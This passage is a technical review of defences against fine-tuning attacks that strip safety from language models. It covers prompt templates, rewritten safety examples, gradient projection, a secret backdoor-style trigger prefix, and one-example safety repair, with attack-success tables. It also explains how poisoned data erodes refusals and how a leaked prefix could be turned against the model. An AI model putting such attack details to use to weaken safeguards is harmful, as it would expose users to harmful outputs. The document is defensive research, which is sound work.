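Customers usually wrap each request in a prompt template, a fixed text that surrounds the user's message in both training and use. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, by Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, tested how the template affects safety by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K mathematics problems for six epochs with several templates. The plain template contains only the markers that Llama expects around a user's message. Another adds the standard introductory text from Alpaca, and a third adds Meta's recommended safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful but safe.

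Lyu and colleagues found that models stayed safer when the safety prompt was added only in use than when it was also present in training. On DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests, ASR rose from 0% to 18.1% with the safety prompt in both training and use. When they trained with the plain template and added the safety prompt only in use, ASR was 1.1%, though accuracy on GSM8K was 30.0%, somewhat below the 33.5% with the safety prompt throughout. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same change reduced ASR from 27.0% to 4.5% and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

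They do not know why this works. Training with the safety prompt may teach the model that ordinary, cooperative answers follow the prompt, which would weaken the prompt's link to refusal. Using different templates for training and deployment is not protective in itself. Training with the plain template and then using the Alpaca one raised ASR to 20.5%, compared with 11.0% when using the plain template for both.

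They then added Bianchi's 2,483 safety examples to the training data. They tested the models on direct harmful requests and on GSM-Danger, a set of 100 prompts that begin like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful request. In one, a calculation about beer for a party is followed by a request for a post inviting friends to a drunk-driving competition. The original model answered 4% of the GSM-Danger prompts harmfully with the plain or Alpaca template and none with the safety prompt. The table shows ASR after fine-tuning, without and with the safety examples.

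| Template in training | Template in use | DirectHarm4, without → with | GSM-Danger, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 11.0% → 0.25% | 22% → 14% |
| Alpaca | Alpaca | 46.4% → 1.25% | 41% → 13% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 15.75% → 2.5% | 38% → 12% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 1.8% → 0.75% | 5% → 4% |
| Alpaca | Safety prompt | 2.0% → 0.75% | 1% → 1% |

When the same template was used in training and in use, the safety examples almost eliminated harmful answers to direct requests, which resemble the examples in style. They were much less effective against harmful requests that looked like the mathematics task. A company that tested only direct requests would have concluded that its model was as safe as before.

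Adding the safety prompt only when the model was in use protected well on both tests, with or without safety examples. However, all 100 GSM-Danger prompts are built on the same harmful request, to write a social media post encouraging dangerous behaviour. The results with safety examples also come from a single training run. The contrast between 0.25% and 14% is large enough to take seriously, but a difference of one or two percentage points on GSM-Danger means little.

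### Rewriting safety examples in the style of the task

If safety examples protect best against requests that resemble them, a company can rewrite its safety examples to resemble its own data. Eiras and colleagues do this with a second language model, such as GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 13B. They give it four samples of the fine-tuning data and one safety example, and it rewrites the example in the style of the samples while keeping the content of the safe answer. If the task consists of multiple-choice questions, for instance, the harmful request and its refusal take that form.

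The method is designed mainly for providers that want to stop customers from weakening a model with innocent-looking data. The tests on Llama-2 7B Chat used PIQA in its usual format and in three manipulated ones. The first told the model that it was an absolutely obedient agent, the second turned the questions into instructions with full-sentence answers, and the third combined the two. Safety examples made up 50% of the mixture. The table gives ASR on Harmful Instructions.

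| Format of the PIQA data | No safety examples | Unchanged examples | Rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Obedient agent | 8.3% | 25.2% | 0.2% |
| Instructions | 64.4% | 42.9% | 0.2% |
| Both | 79.8% | 77.1% | 0.2% |

Rewriting the safety examples also reduced how many were needed. In most cases, models trained on a mixture with 1% rewritten examples had an attack success rate (ASR) below 5%. For the combined manipulation, ASR never fell below 40% with unchanged examples, even at a 50% ratio. With GPT-3.5 and a 10% ratio, ASR was 0% for every format with rewritten examples, but with unchanged ones it was 23.9% for the obedient agent and 12.1% for the combination.

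Rewritten safety examples did not have the same advantage for honest customers. Fine-tuning on PIQA in its usual format did not weaken safety on Harmful Instructions, so there was no damage for either kind of example to repair. On Harmful Questions, unchanged examples did better, with an ASR of 3% against 11% for rewritten ones. Unchanged examples also did better when the task was general-knowledge questions (3% against 9%) or sentence completion (0% against 19%). Rewritten examples also tended to cause more refusals of harmless XSTest questions. The provider has to rewrite the examples for every customer, and a customer could design data that makes the rewriting go wrong.

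Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, tested a simpler kind of matching on honest data. They first found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 requests for lists or poems raised ASR most for harmful requests in the same style. They then trained on 10,000 examples in one style plus 50 safety examples (0.5%) from Bianchi's collection, inserting the style's standard phrase into each safety example. For Dolly, which has about 15,000 examples in many styles, they inserted common phrases from the data instead.

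The table shows the change in ASR after fine-tuning, in percentage points. For the first three rows, the harmful test requests had the same style as the training data. For Dolly, the requests kept their original wording.

| Training data | No safety data | 50 unchanged examples | 50 rewritten by Eiras's method | 50 style-matched examples | Safety prompt only in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −2.2 | −3.6 | +2.0 |
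| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | +22.4 | −1.5 | +11.2 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | +8.6 | −8.6 | +31.0 |
| Dolly | +41.6 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −4.5 | +11.2 |

For poems and legal documents, only the style-matched examples kept the model as safe as it was originally. Eiras's method did about as well as leaving the examples unchanged, so the benefit seems to depend on how the examples are rewritten. The safety prompt was less reliable here than in the GSM8K experiments. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ASR on Dolly rose 37.6 points with the safety prompt, compared with 29.5 points with no defence.

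The results for lists and Dolly are encouraging for companies with ordinary data. Fifty unchanged examples, about 0.3% of the Dolly mixture, prevented a rise in ASR of more than 40 points. Bianchi and colleagues recommended far more, 500 to 1,000, but for models that had never learned to refuse. Xiao and colleagues also used a low learning rate of 5e-6, which may have made refusals easier to preserve. Matching the style of the safety examples to the training data is worthwhile when that data has one distinctive form and users will write their requests in the same form. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on legal documents, ASR on requests for harmful legal documents rose by 44.5 points with 50 unchanged examples and fell by 6.4 points with 50 matched ones.

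## Training rules that get more from each safety example

A company can also get more protection from a small safety set by changing how training uses it. Plain mixing treats a refusal like any other training example, so harmful examples in the customer's data can outweigh it. Other training rules treat safety examples differently from task examples, and some work with 10 to 100 safety examples in cases where plain mixing doesn't protect the model enough. Most of the tests use poisoned data, so they are less informative about customers whose data are harmless.

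### Removing the part of an update that harms safety

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much task data and safety data conflict, using the cosine similarity between the gradients of their losses. The similarity is negative when an update that reduces one loss would increase the other. With harmless task data it was 0.02, so there was no conflict. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the task data were harmful and to −0.16 when all of them were.

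At every training step, SafeGrad computes g_task, the gradient on a batch of the customer's data, and g_safe, the gradient on a batch of safety examples. If their dot product is negative, the method removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety:

g′_task = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe.

Otherwise it leaves g_task unchanged. The weights then change by −η(g′_task + ρ g_safe), where η is the learning rate and ρ, normally 1, sets the weight of the safety loss.

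Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_task = (1, −5) and g_safe = (1, 1). The dot product is −4 and ‖g_safe‖² is 2, so the formula adds 2g_safe to the task gradient. The result is (3, −3), which is perpendicular to g_safe, and adding g_safe gives a combined gradient of (4, −2). For a small step, each loss falls by η times the dot product of its own gradient and the combined gradient, so the task loss falls by 14η and the safety loss by 2η. Adding the original gradients would have given (2, −4), which lowers the task loss by 22η but raises the safety loss by 2η.

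This guarantee covers only small steps and the safety examples in the current batch, and it assumes plain gradient descent. Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, so the actual update need not be perpendicular to g_safe. *Safety Anchor* (2026) objects more broadly that a model has so many weights that training can reach the harmful behaviour another way. Either gradient can be projected, and *NeuronGuard* (2026) picks between them at random so that neither the task nor safety is always compromised.

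When the fine-tuning data is harmless, the projection may change the gradient little, at least at the start. This fits Springer and colleagues' theory, in which benign fine-tuning turns toward the safety-sensitive directions only after its first steps. SafeGrad recomputes both gradients at each step, so it could in principle catch this shift, but its main experiments all used poisoned data.

### Matching a distribution instead of one answer

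SafeGrad also changes what the model learns from a safety example. Ordinary training raises the probability of one written refusal. SafeGrad instead keeps a frozen copy of the aligned checkpoint and trains the new model to predict the same probabilities for every possible next token. If P₀ is the aligned checkpoint's distribution, P_θ the new model's and x a safety request, the safety loss is the average of

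KL(P₀(· | x) ‖ P_θ(· | x)).

A hypothetical example shows how much more information this provides. Before choosing a token, a model scores each candidate, and training raises or lowers each score in proportion to the target probability minus the current probability. Suppose the written refusal begins with "I".

| First word | Aligned checkpoint | Model during fine-tuning | Push from ordinary loss | Push from KL loss |
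|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| "Sorry" | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| All others | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both losses lower the probability of "Sure". The ordinary loss also lowers the probability of "Sorry", which is a good way to begin a refusal, because its target is 1 for "I" and 0 for everything else. It would keep doing this even after the model had fully recovered. The KL loss restores "I" and "Sorry" to their original proportions and then stops changing them.

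Yi and colleagues tested how many safety examples SafeGrad needs. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples, of which 90% were film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative and 10% were harmful requests with compliant answers. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to 1,000 BeaverTails requests that Llama-Guard-3-8B judged unsafe. The score was 51.0% with no defence. With SafeGrad, it was 4.6% with 10 safety examples, 3.5% with 20, 3.7% with 50 and 3.9% with either 100 or 200. The differences among the scores for 20 or more examples are small enough to be chance.

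When they kept the projection but used the ordinary loss, 10 safety examples gave a harmful score of 31.5%, and they needed at least 100 to get a score comparable to KL's. They attribute the difference to KL's richer signal. Memorization may also contribute, because a model can memorize ten fixed refusals, which leaves the ordinary loss with almost no gradient even if the model refuses nothing else.

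These runs trained heavily on a small safety set. Each took about 1,000 steps, and every step included a batch of safety examples. If those batches were as large as the task batches, the model trained on each of the ten examples about a thousand times. The safety loss also had the same weight as the task loss (λ = 1), whereas mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 others gives λ = 0.1. Some of SafeGrad's advantage over plain mixing may therefore come from this higher weight.

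SafeGrad's advantage over plain mixing grew with the share of harmful examples in the customer's data. At 5% harmful data, plain mixing with 100 safety examples did as well as SafeGrad, scoring 3.1% against 3.3%. At 10%, plain mixing scored 16.7% and SafeGrad 3.9%. At 25%, plain mixing scored 37.5% and SafeGrad 4.2%.

SafeGrad also needs a lot of GPU resources, which Yi and colleagues measured as memory multiplied by time. A 1,000-step run used 7.3 gigabyte-hours without a defence, 14.4 with the projection and ordinary loss, and 27.7 with KL, which also requires running the frozen model. The harmful scores for these runs, which apparently used 20% harmful data, were 54.1%, 11.7% and 4.4% respectively.

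A model trained to copy the aligned checkpoint's distribution also inherits the checkpoint's faults. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado show this using a loss closely related to the KL loss, which matches the checkpoint's scores before they are turned into probabilities. Matching lowered Mistral-7B's attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench far less than training on written refusals did, because it preserved the behaviour of a model whose ASR was 52.1% to begin with. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the opposite fault. Before any fine-tuning, it refused 72.4% of difficult but harmless OR-Bench requests. Fine-tuning without safety data cut that to 11.1%, and matching raised it back to 74.9%.

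Combining matching with written refusals gave Llama a reasonable compromise. Its HarmBench ASR was 1.4%, about the same as with refusals alone, and it refused 10.5% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 24.9% for refusals alone. With matching alone, its ASR was 4.9% and it refused 4.5% of the harmless questions. Matching alone therefore suits a company that only wants to preserve refusals it is already satisfied with.

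### A secret prefix that calls up refusals

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, use a backdoor trigger to make a model behave safely. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a few training examples containing a trigger phrase, and the trained model then misbehaves whenever the phrase appears in a prompt. Here the trigger is a secret prefix of 150 random tokens, which the provider puts before the system prompt of each safety example. The provider leaves the customer's examples unchanged and trains on both. After deployment, the provider adds the same prefix to every query.

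When the training data pairs harmful requests with both compliant answers and refusals, all in the same format, the model tends to learn whichever response is more common. The prefix lets it learn both, complying when the prefix is absent and refusing when it is present.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples plus 11 safety examples, one for each HEx-PHI category. They then gave the models 275 other HEx-PHI requests and counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

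| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat ASR | GPT-3.5 Turbo ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 100 harmful examples | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With 11 safety examples, no prefix | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With 11 safety examples, secret prefix | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The same 11 examples went from partly protecting Llama to protecting it almost fully. Training with the prefix was essential, because adding it to queries for a model trained without it left the attack success rate (ASR) at 33.1%. Coverage also mattered, as 11 requests drawn at random from the same source gave an ASR of 7.6%, and 11 written by a language model gave 20.7%.

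The gain was smaller when the harmful examples came with a real task. The prefix lowered Llama's ASR from 22.6% to 10.6% when the same 100 harmful examples were combined with 1,000 dialogues to summarize, and from 14.6% to 6.9% when they were combined with 1,000 database queries to write. Wang and colleagues also tried both tasks with no harmful data and 55 prefixed safety examples. The ASR was 0.7% for both, compared with 6.6% and 8.7% after fine-tuning without safety examples, but they did not test 55 unprefixed examples for comparison.

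The protection depends on the provider controlling how people use the model. When Wang and colleagues left out the prefix at the point of use, Llama's ASR rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out too, so the method does little to protect openly released models. The prefix must also stay secret, because a malicious customer who knew it could put it in front of harmful training examples and break its link to refusal. This is one reason to use random tokens, which are hard to guess. They also worked better than readable text of similar length, with an ASR of 3.6% against 7.3% for a safety prompt written by GPT-4. A company protecting its own assistant from accidental damage has no attacker among its trainers, so it only needs to add the prefix every time.

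Over-refusal is a concern because every training example with the prefix is a refusal and every later query carries the prefix. Scores on general knowledge, science questions and conversation stayed close to those of the undefended models, so the model had not learned to refuse everything. But none of those tests focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal usually appears.

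### Safety as something a model can forget

Continual learning is the study of how to teach a model a new task without making it forget old ones. *Unforgotten Safety* treats safety training as the old task and compares six methods from that field. The researchers first trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked similar, with helpful answers. They then used LoRA to fine-tune it on 5,000 mathematics problems (GSM8K), 5,000 film-review sentences (SST2) or 10,000 programming tasks.

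The six methods keep different things from the safety training:

- DER (Dark Experience Replay) stores some safety examples with the aligned model's scores for every token, and trains the new model to reproduce those scores.
- A-GEM uses the same projection formula as SafeGrad, but never adds the safety gradient to the update.
- Refresh Learning trains on stored safety examples again, with a small unlearning step before each update.
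- LwF (Learning without Forgetting) keeps the model's internal states on the customer's own data close to those of the aligned model.
- EWC (Elastic Weight Consolidation) penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the safety data.
- MagMax trains normally, then merges the weight changes from safety training and task training, keeping the larger change for each weight.

For the methods that reuse safety examples, the researchers used 5% as many safety examples as task examples, or 250 each for mathematics and film reviews and 500 for programming. LwF and MagMax use none at this stage, and EWC needs safety data only beforehand, to estimate which weights matter. The table gives the ASR averaged over AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and HEx-PHI, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. Each cell lists the results for mathematics, film reviews and programming, in that order.

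| Method | Safety examples reused | ASR, harmless data | ASR, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 66.0 / 6.2 / 46.4% | 76.7 / 78.3 / 86.9% |
| Plain mixing | 250–500 | not reported | 5.8 / 6.4 / 7.2% |
| DER | 250–500 | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.5% | 2.3 / 5.9 / 1.7% |
| A-GEM | 250–500 | 0.9 / 1.6 / 0.4% | 16.6 / 15.0 / 6.8% |
| Refresh Learning | 250–500 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.0% | not reported |
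| LwF | 0 | 2.7 / 2.1 / 4.3% | 2.7 / 2.1 / 4.3% |
| MagMax | 0 | 16.0 / 2.2 / 9.3% | not reported |
| EWC | 0 | 44.8 / 1.6 / 8.7% | not reported |

With harmless data, every method that reused safety examples kept the ASR below 2%, so the choice of rule made little difference. With poisoned data, A-GEM did worse than plain mixing in two of the three tasks, while DER did better in all three. SafeGrad combines A-GEM's projection with a loss much like DER's, which trains the model to match the aligned model's predictions. These results suggest that the loss provides more of the protection than the projection does. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the projection, though, because A-GEM can't undo a harmful update that it failed to block.

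DER also needed few safety examples. When 10% of the mathematics training data were harmful, the ASR was 2.3% with 250 safety examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50 (1% of the task data). With 250 examples, the ASR rose to 4.8% when 30% of the data were harmful. However, DER reduced accuracy somewhat and caused some over-refusal. After training on harmless data, the model with DER solved 22.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 24.8% without protection. After training on poisoned data, it refused between 9% and 16% of harmless requests on average over three tests, compared with about 1% for the unprotected model.

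LwF stands out in the table because it reused no safety examples and refused at most 3% of harmless requests. Its figures for poisoned data need checking because they match those for harmless data to the decimal in all three tasks, which is unlikely to happen by chance. With 20% harmful mathematics data, its ASR was 55.6%.

The 250 examples preserved safety that the original 10,000 had instilled, so they do not replace the larger set. They also came from that set, so the model practised refusals it had already learned. A company that customizes someone else's chat model can still use DER without the original safety data, because the aligned model can produce the scores DER needs for any set of requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did this with released Mistral and Llama models, using requests from a public collection.

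### Earlier methods with larger safety sets

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between 100 training steps on safety examples and 900 on the task. Each phase adds a penalty to the loss, (ρ/2)‖w − w₀‖², where w is the current weights and w₀ the weights at the end of the previous phase. Without the penalty, the weights change so much during the long task phase that the short safety phase can't reverse the change.

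The Lisa experiments used the same 10,000 BeaverTails examples as safety data that had been used to align the base version of Llama-2-7B. The model was then fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest film reviews. The BeaverTails moderation model judged 51.6% of its answers unsafe with no defence, 49.0% with alternation alone, and 40.2% with both alternation and the penalty. Simply mixing 1,000 safety examples into the fine-tuning data gave 43.9%. When the fine-tuning data was entirely harmless, Lisa made almost no difference, with 34.9% of answers judged unsafe compared with 34.6% without it.

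Most of the protection came from the penalty. With the penalty and no safety examples, the harmful score was 32.3%, but accuracy on the film reviews fell from about 95% to 87%. The safety examples therefore mainly let the model move far enough to learn the task. Lisa doesn't strictly need 10,000 of them. *Unforgotten Safety* tested it on poisoned mathematics data and reports an ASR of 1.8% with 250 safety examples and 3.1% with 50.

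*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses safe data to clean the customer's dataset. It trains a model on both sets together, lowers the weight of customer examples that the model fits badly, and then discards the lowest-ranked ones. The method assumes that if an example is hard to fit alongside safe data, it probably conflicts with that data. In the main test, the safe set was 112,000 general instructions, and the customer's data contained 90,000 harmless examples and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones.

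When Shen and colleagues used SEAL to remove the lowest-ranked 20% of the training data, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama-3-8B-Instruct model's HEx-PHI answers in 69.3% of comparisons with a model trained on all the data. The win rate was 56.3% when they removed 20% at random, 64.5% when they mixed in safety examples amounting to 2% to 3% of the data, and 77.3% when they combined mixing with SEAL. Filtering helps much less when the data contains nothing harmful. With harmless data and a safe set of 49,900 examples, SEAL's win rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 52.6%, slightly below the 53.5% for random removal.

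### Results from other researchers' tests

The results reported by a method's inventors can be hard to reproduce. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods with its own on mathematics data plus harmful examples equal to 10% of that data's size. The table shows averages over four sources of harmful data. Here the ASR is the share of answers that GPT-4o mini rated above 2 for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5.

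| Method | Qwen2.5-7B ASR | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B ASR | Llama-3.2-3B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.0% | 77.7% | 30.6% | 62.3% |
| No defence | 87.9% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 72.3% |
| Plain mixing (3%) | 73.6% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Lisa | 19.1% | 78.5% | 24.2% | 65.0% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2% | 85.7% | 71.8% | 64.3% |
| SPARD (3%) | 9.5% | 85.8% | 12.1% | 71.2% |

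SafeGrad did far worse here than in its own paper, where it kept the harmful score below 6% on average for each of three models. On Llama, it failed almost completely against one of the four sources, with an attack success rate of 98.4%. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high, which may partly explain this, but the models, tasks and judges also differed. Lisa kept both models about as safe as they had been, mostly by preventing them from learning much mathematics.

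The secret prefix has also had mixed results elsewhere. Yi and colleagues tested it on film reviews with 100 safety examples and averaged the results over five levels of poisoning. Compared with plain mixing, the prefix lowered the harmful score from 31.6% to 6.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but raised it from 30.3% to 42.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

After each task step, SPARD checks the loss L on one safety example and corrects the model only if L is above a limit τ. The correction moves the weights by −((L − τ)/‖g_safe‖²) g_safe, where g_safe is the gradient of L. This is the smallest change that should bring the loss back to τ, and SPARD caps its size. The method added 8% to training time, compared with 54% for SafeGrad. With randomly chosen safety examples, the average attack success rate for Qwen was 15.9%. Choosing examples that were both varied and similar to the training data lowered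 it to 9.5%. The candidate safety examples came from the same four collections as the harmful training examples and the test requests, so the protection may be weaker against kinds of harmful data that the safety set doesn't resemble.

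## Restoring safety after fine-tuning

A company may notice only after customization that its model has stopped refusing harmful requests, or it may want to use a model that somebody else customized. It can then repair the customized model with a second, much shorter round of training on only safety examples. Unlike mixing, this round includes no task examples to keep the model good at its task, so the company has to stop after a few weight updates, before the model changes much in other ways.

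Zhang and colleagues reported in *Safety at One Shot* (ICLR 2026) that a single safety example can be enough to restore a fine-tuned model's safety. Another team has since tried the method on models whose safety was more badly damaged, and it often failed.

### Ten updates on a single refusal

Zhang and colleagues started with 256 candidate examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The requests covered 11 categories and came mostly from an earlier collection of attacks on chatbots. They then treated choosing among the examples as a two-level optimization problem. The inner level repairs the model with a given selection, and the outer level searches for the selection that produces the best repaired model.

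Let w be a list of 256 zeros and ones that marks the selected examples, with exactly m ones. The inner level starts from the customized weights and looks for the weights θ that minimize

−Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ),

where xᵢ is the request in candidate i and yᵢ its refusal. Write P_w for the answer probabilities of the resulting model, P₀ for those of the aligned checkpoint and P* for those of the customized model before repair. The outer level chooses w to minimize

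E_harm[KL(P₀ ‖ P_w)] + E_task[KL(P* ‖ P_w)] + λ‖w‖².

The first term is small when the repaired model handles harmful requests the way the aligned checkpoint did. The second is small when it handles task requests the way the customized model does. The third has no effect on the choice, because ‖w‖² = m for every list with exactly m ones. Zhang and colleagues say that the third term encourages sparse selections if the entries of w may be fractions. But if the fractions must still sum to 1, it favors spreading the weight across candidates, since a weight of 1/256 on every candidate gives ‖w‖² = 1/256, while a single choice gives 1.

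With one safety example (m = 1), the problem amounts to repairing a copy of the model with each candidate and keeping the best copy. The best example pairs the request "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a short refusal that tells the user to follow security guidelines. Zhang and colleagues trained on it for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002, so the whole repair takes ten weight updates, one per epoch. Scoring the candidates requires both harmful requests and task examples, but the researchers used the same example for several models and tasks, so a company could copy it instead of repeating the search.

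The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. Each cell shows the rate after customization and then after repair.

| Customization data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 0.0% | 98.5 → 16.4% | 98.8 → 10.0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4 → 0.0% | 100 → 17.0% | 100 → 10.6% |
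| Database queries | 18.5 → 0.0% | 34.5 → 17.0% | 27.0 → 9.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.6 → 0.0% | 29.4 → 16.4% | 14.5 → 9.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9 → 0.0% | 45.2 → 18.5% | 33.9 → 10.3% |
| Dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 99.1 → 0.0% | 98.5 → 17.0% | 99.1 → 10.6% |

The repair barely affected task performance, lowering scores for database queries, mathematics and summaries by at most 0.3 points. It worked even when the harmful data contained the same request used in the repair, answered with advice to bribe the security staff or hire hackers.

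In every row, the repaired model was safer than the original. Mistral answered 23.6% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and between 16.4% and 18.5% after repair. The ten updates therefore made the model refuse some harmful requests that the original had answered, but they could also have made it refuse more harmless ones.

### A poor choice leaves some of the damage

The choice of example made a large difference. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had raised the attack success rate (ASR) of a Llama-2-7B-Chat model to 95.2%. Zhang and colleagues repaired this model several times, each time with a single refusal from a different category of harm. A refusal to help with counterfeiting, from the illegal activity category, lowered the ASR to 0.6%, and one about private data lowered it to 1.2%. The ASR was about 3% after a refusal about fraud, child abuse or physical harm, 5.8% after one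 about political campaigning, and 8.2% after one about adult content. The least effective refusals were about hate speech and economic harm (12.4% each), personal financial advice (15.2%) and malware (16.4%).

Three requests that were more general worked better. The one about security checks and another asking how to do "something harmful or illegal" both lowered the ASR to 0%, and "How can I cause damage?" lowered it to 0.3%. A company that picked one refusal at random from the 11 categories would have ended up with an average ASR of 7.4%, compared with 0% for the original model.

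It isn't clear why a refusal about counterfeiting works so much better than one about ransomware. Zhang and colleagues explain one-example repair with gradient overlap scores, but those scores cover only the three general examples, all of which worked. Scores for the malware and financial examples would show whether the measure distinguishes good examples from poor ones.

The answer in a safety example does not have to be a proper refusal. When Zhang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from Anthropic's HH collection, the best one paired "Tell me something bad" with a reply that the assistant didn't understand the question. Training on that example alone lowered the attack success rate of the damaged Llama-3.1-8B model from 95.5% to 0%, and Mistral's from 98.5% to 19.6%. The reply has almost no content about harm, so the repair must rely on what the model had already learned.

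They also tried more than one safety example on three models fine-tuned on database queries and 100 harmful examples. Safety hardly improved beyond the first example, and task performance began to drop noticeably, so they concluded that one example is best. But if they kept to 10 epochs, every added example also lengthened the training, and the extra updates may have caused the drop. A fairer test would have compared one refusal seen ten times with ten different refusals seen once each.

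### How one refusal compared with other methods

Zhang and colleagues compared their repair with seven other methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they had fine-tuned on database queries. Two of these, Lisa and the secret prefix, use safety examples during fine-tuning. Vaccine perturbs the model's internal states during the original safety training so that its safety is harder to damage later. Qi and colleagues' ConstrainedSFT protects the first tokens of an answer, and STAR-DSS adjusts the training signal token by token according to how safe the text is. Antidote removes weights that seem responsible for harmful answers, and DirectionAlign resets some weights to their values in the aligned checkpoint.

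| Method | ASR | Query score | MMLU | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8% | none |
| Vaccine | 14.6% | 99.4 | 45.1% | 1.09 |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.6% | 0.20 |
| Antidote | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.1% | 0.04 |
| Secret prefix | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.2% | 0.21 |
| ConstrainedSFT | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.3% | 0.25 |
| DirectionAlign | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.9% | 1.33 |
| STAR-DSS | 0.0% | 99.0 | 45.7% | 2.45 |
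| Repair with one refusal | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.8% | 0.02 |

STAR-DSS restored safety as well as the single refusal did, so the main advantage of the single refusal was speed. It took a little over a minute, while STAR-DSS took almost two and a half hours. Zhang and colleagues don't separately report how long it takes to choose the example. The comparison also covers only one task, on which the damage was mild.

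They used ten safety examples for GPT-4.1, a closed model, because OpenAI's service did not accept fewer. Fine-tuning had raised the model's attack success rate from 0% to 12.4% with database queries and to 96.4% with 100 harmful examples. The ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0% in both cases, and the MMLU score of the model fine-tuned on database queries stayed within 0.1 points of the original.

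### One example, ten or fifty

Guo and colleagues repaired Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models after benign fine-tuning on Alpaca. They report that 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate on HEx-PHI back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

Guo and colleagues report no attempts with fewer than 10 examples in the first case or fewer than 50 in the second, so their results are consistent with the claim that one example is enough. For the same reason, the results don't show that fifty times as much fine-tuning requires five times as many examples to repair.

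The two repairs also differ less in the amount of training than in the number of examples. Guo and colleagues trained for five epochs in batches of 8, at a learning rate of 0.00001. Ten examples make two batches, so five epochs take ten updates, the same number as in the one-example repair. Fifty examples make seven batches and take 35 updates. For direct requests, the number of updates may matter more than the number of different refusals.

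Other differences make it hard to compare the two studies directly. Both used HEx-PHI, but with different judges. Zhang and colleagues damaged safety with harmful data or narrow tasks, and the narrow tasks alone never raised Llama's ASR above 31%. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, 100 Alpaca examples raised it to between 60% and 86%. Their detailed recovery results are for models that had extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 refusals and an ASR of 0% before customization. That probably explains why their Qwen models returned to 0%, while the standard Qwen model in the other study returned only to about 10%. Guo and colleagues do not say where the repair examples came from. If they came from the extra safety training data, the repair retrained the models on refusals they had already learned.

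After the repair with 50 examples, Guo and colleagues ran three general tests but did not measure how well the models still followed Alpaca-style instructions. For models customized with LoRA, no score fell by more than 0.7 points. Full fine-tuning gave less stable results. In the models with extra training on about 10,000 refusals, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ fell from 66.5% to 55.8% for Llama and from 78.6% to 65.5% for Qwen, although their MMLU scores rose slightly. Guo and colleagues mention the drop for Llama but do not explain it.

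### Repair after heavier damage

Li, He and colleagues (2026) had much less success with one example when they compared that repair with their own method in *TRACE*. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B for five epochs on harmful data, alone or mixed with task data, and measured safety on StrongREJECT. The table shows the ASR before and after repair, converted from the share of safe answers they report.

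| Customization data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples (Shadow Alignment) | 82 → 0% | 97 → 64% |
| 500 harmful examples (PureBad) | 90 → 33% | 95 → 47% |
| 1,000 harmful examples (SafeRLHF) | 89 → 87% | 98 → 98% |
| Dialogue summaries and PureBad | 89 → 53% | 98 → 76% |
| Database queries and PureBad | 80 → 65% | 96 → 93% |
| School mathematics and PureBad | 88 → 67% | 99 → 60% |

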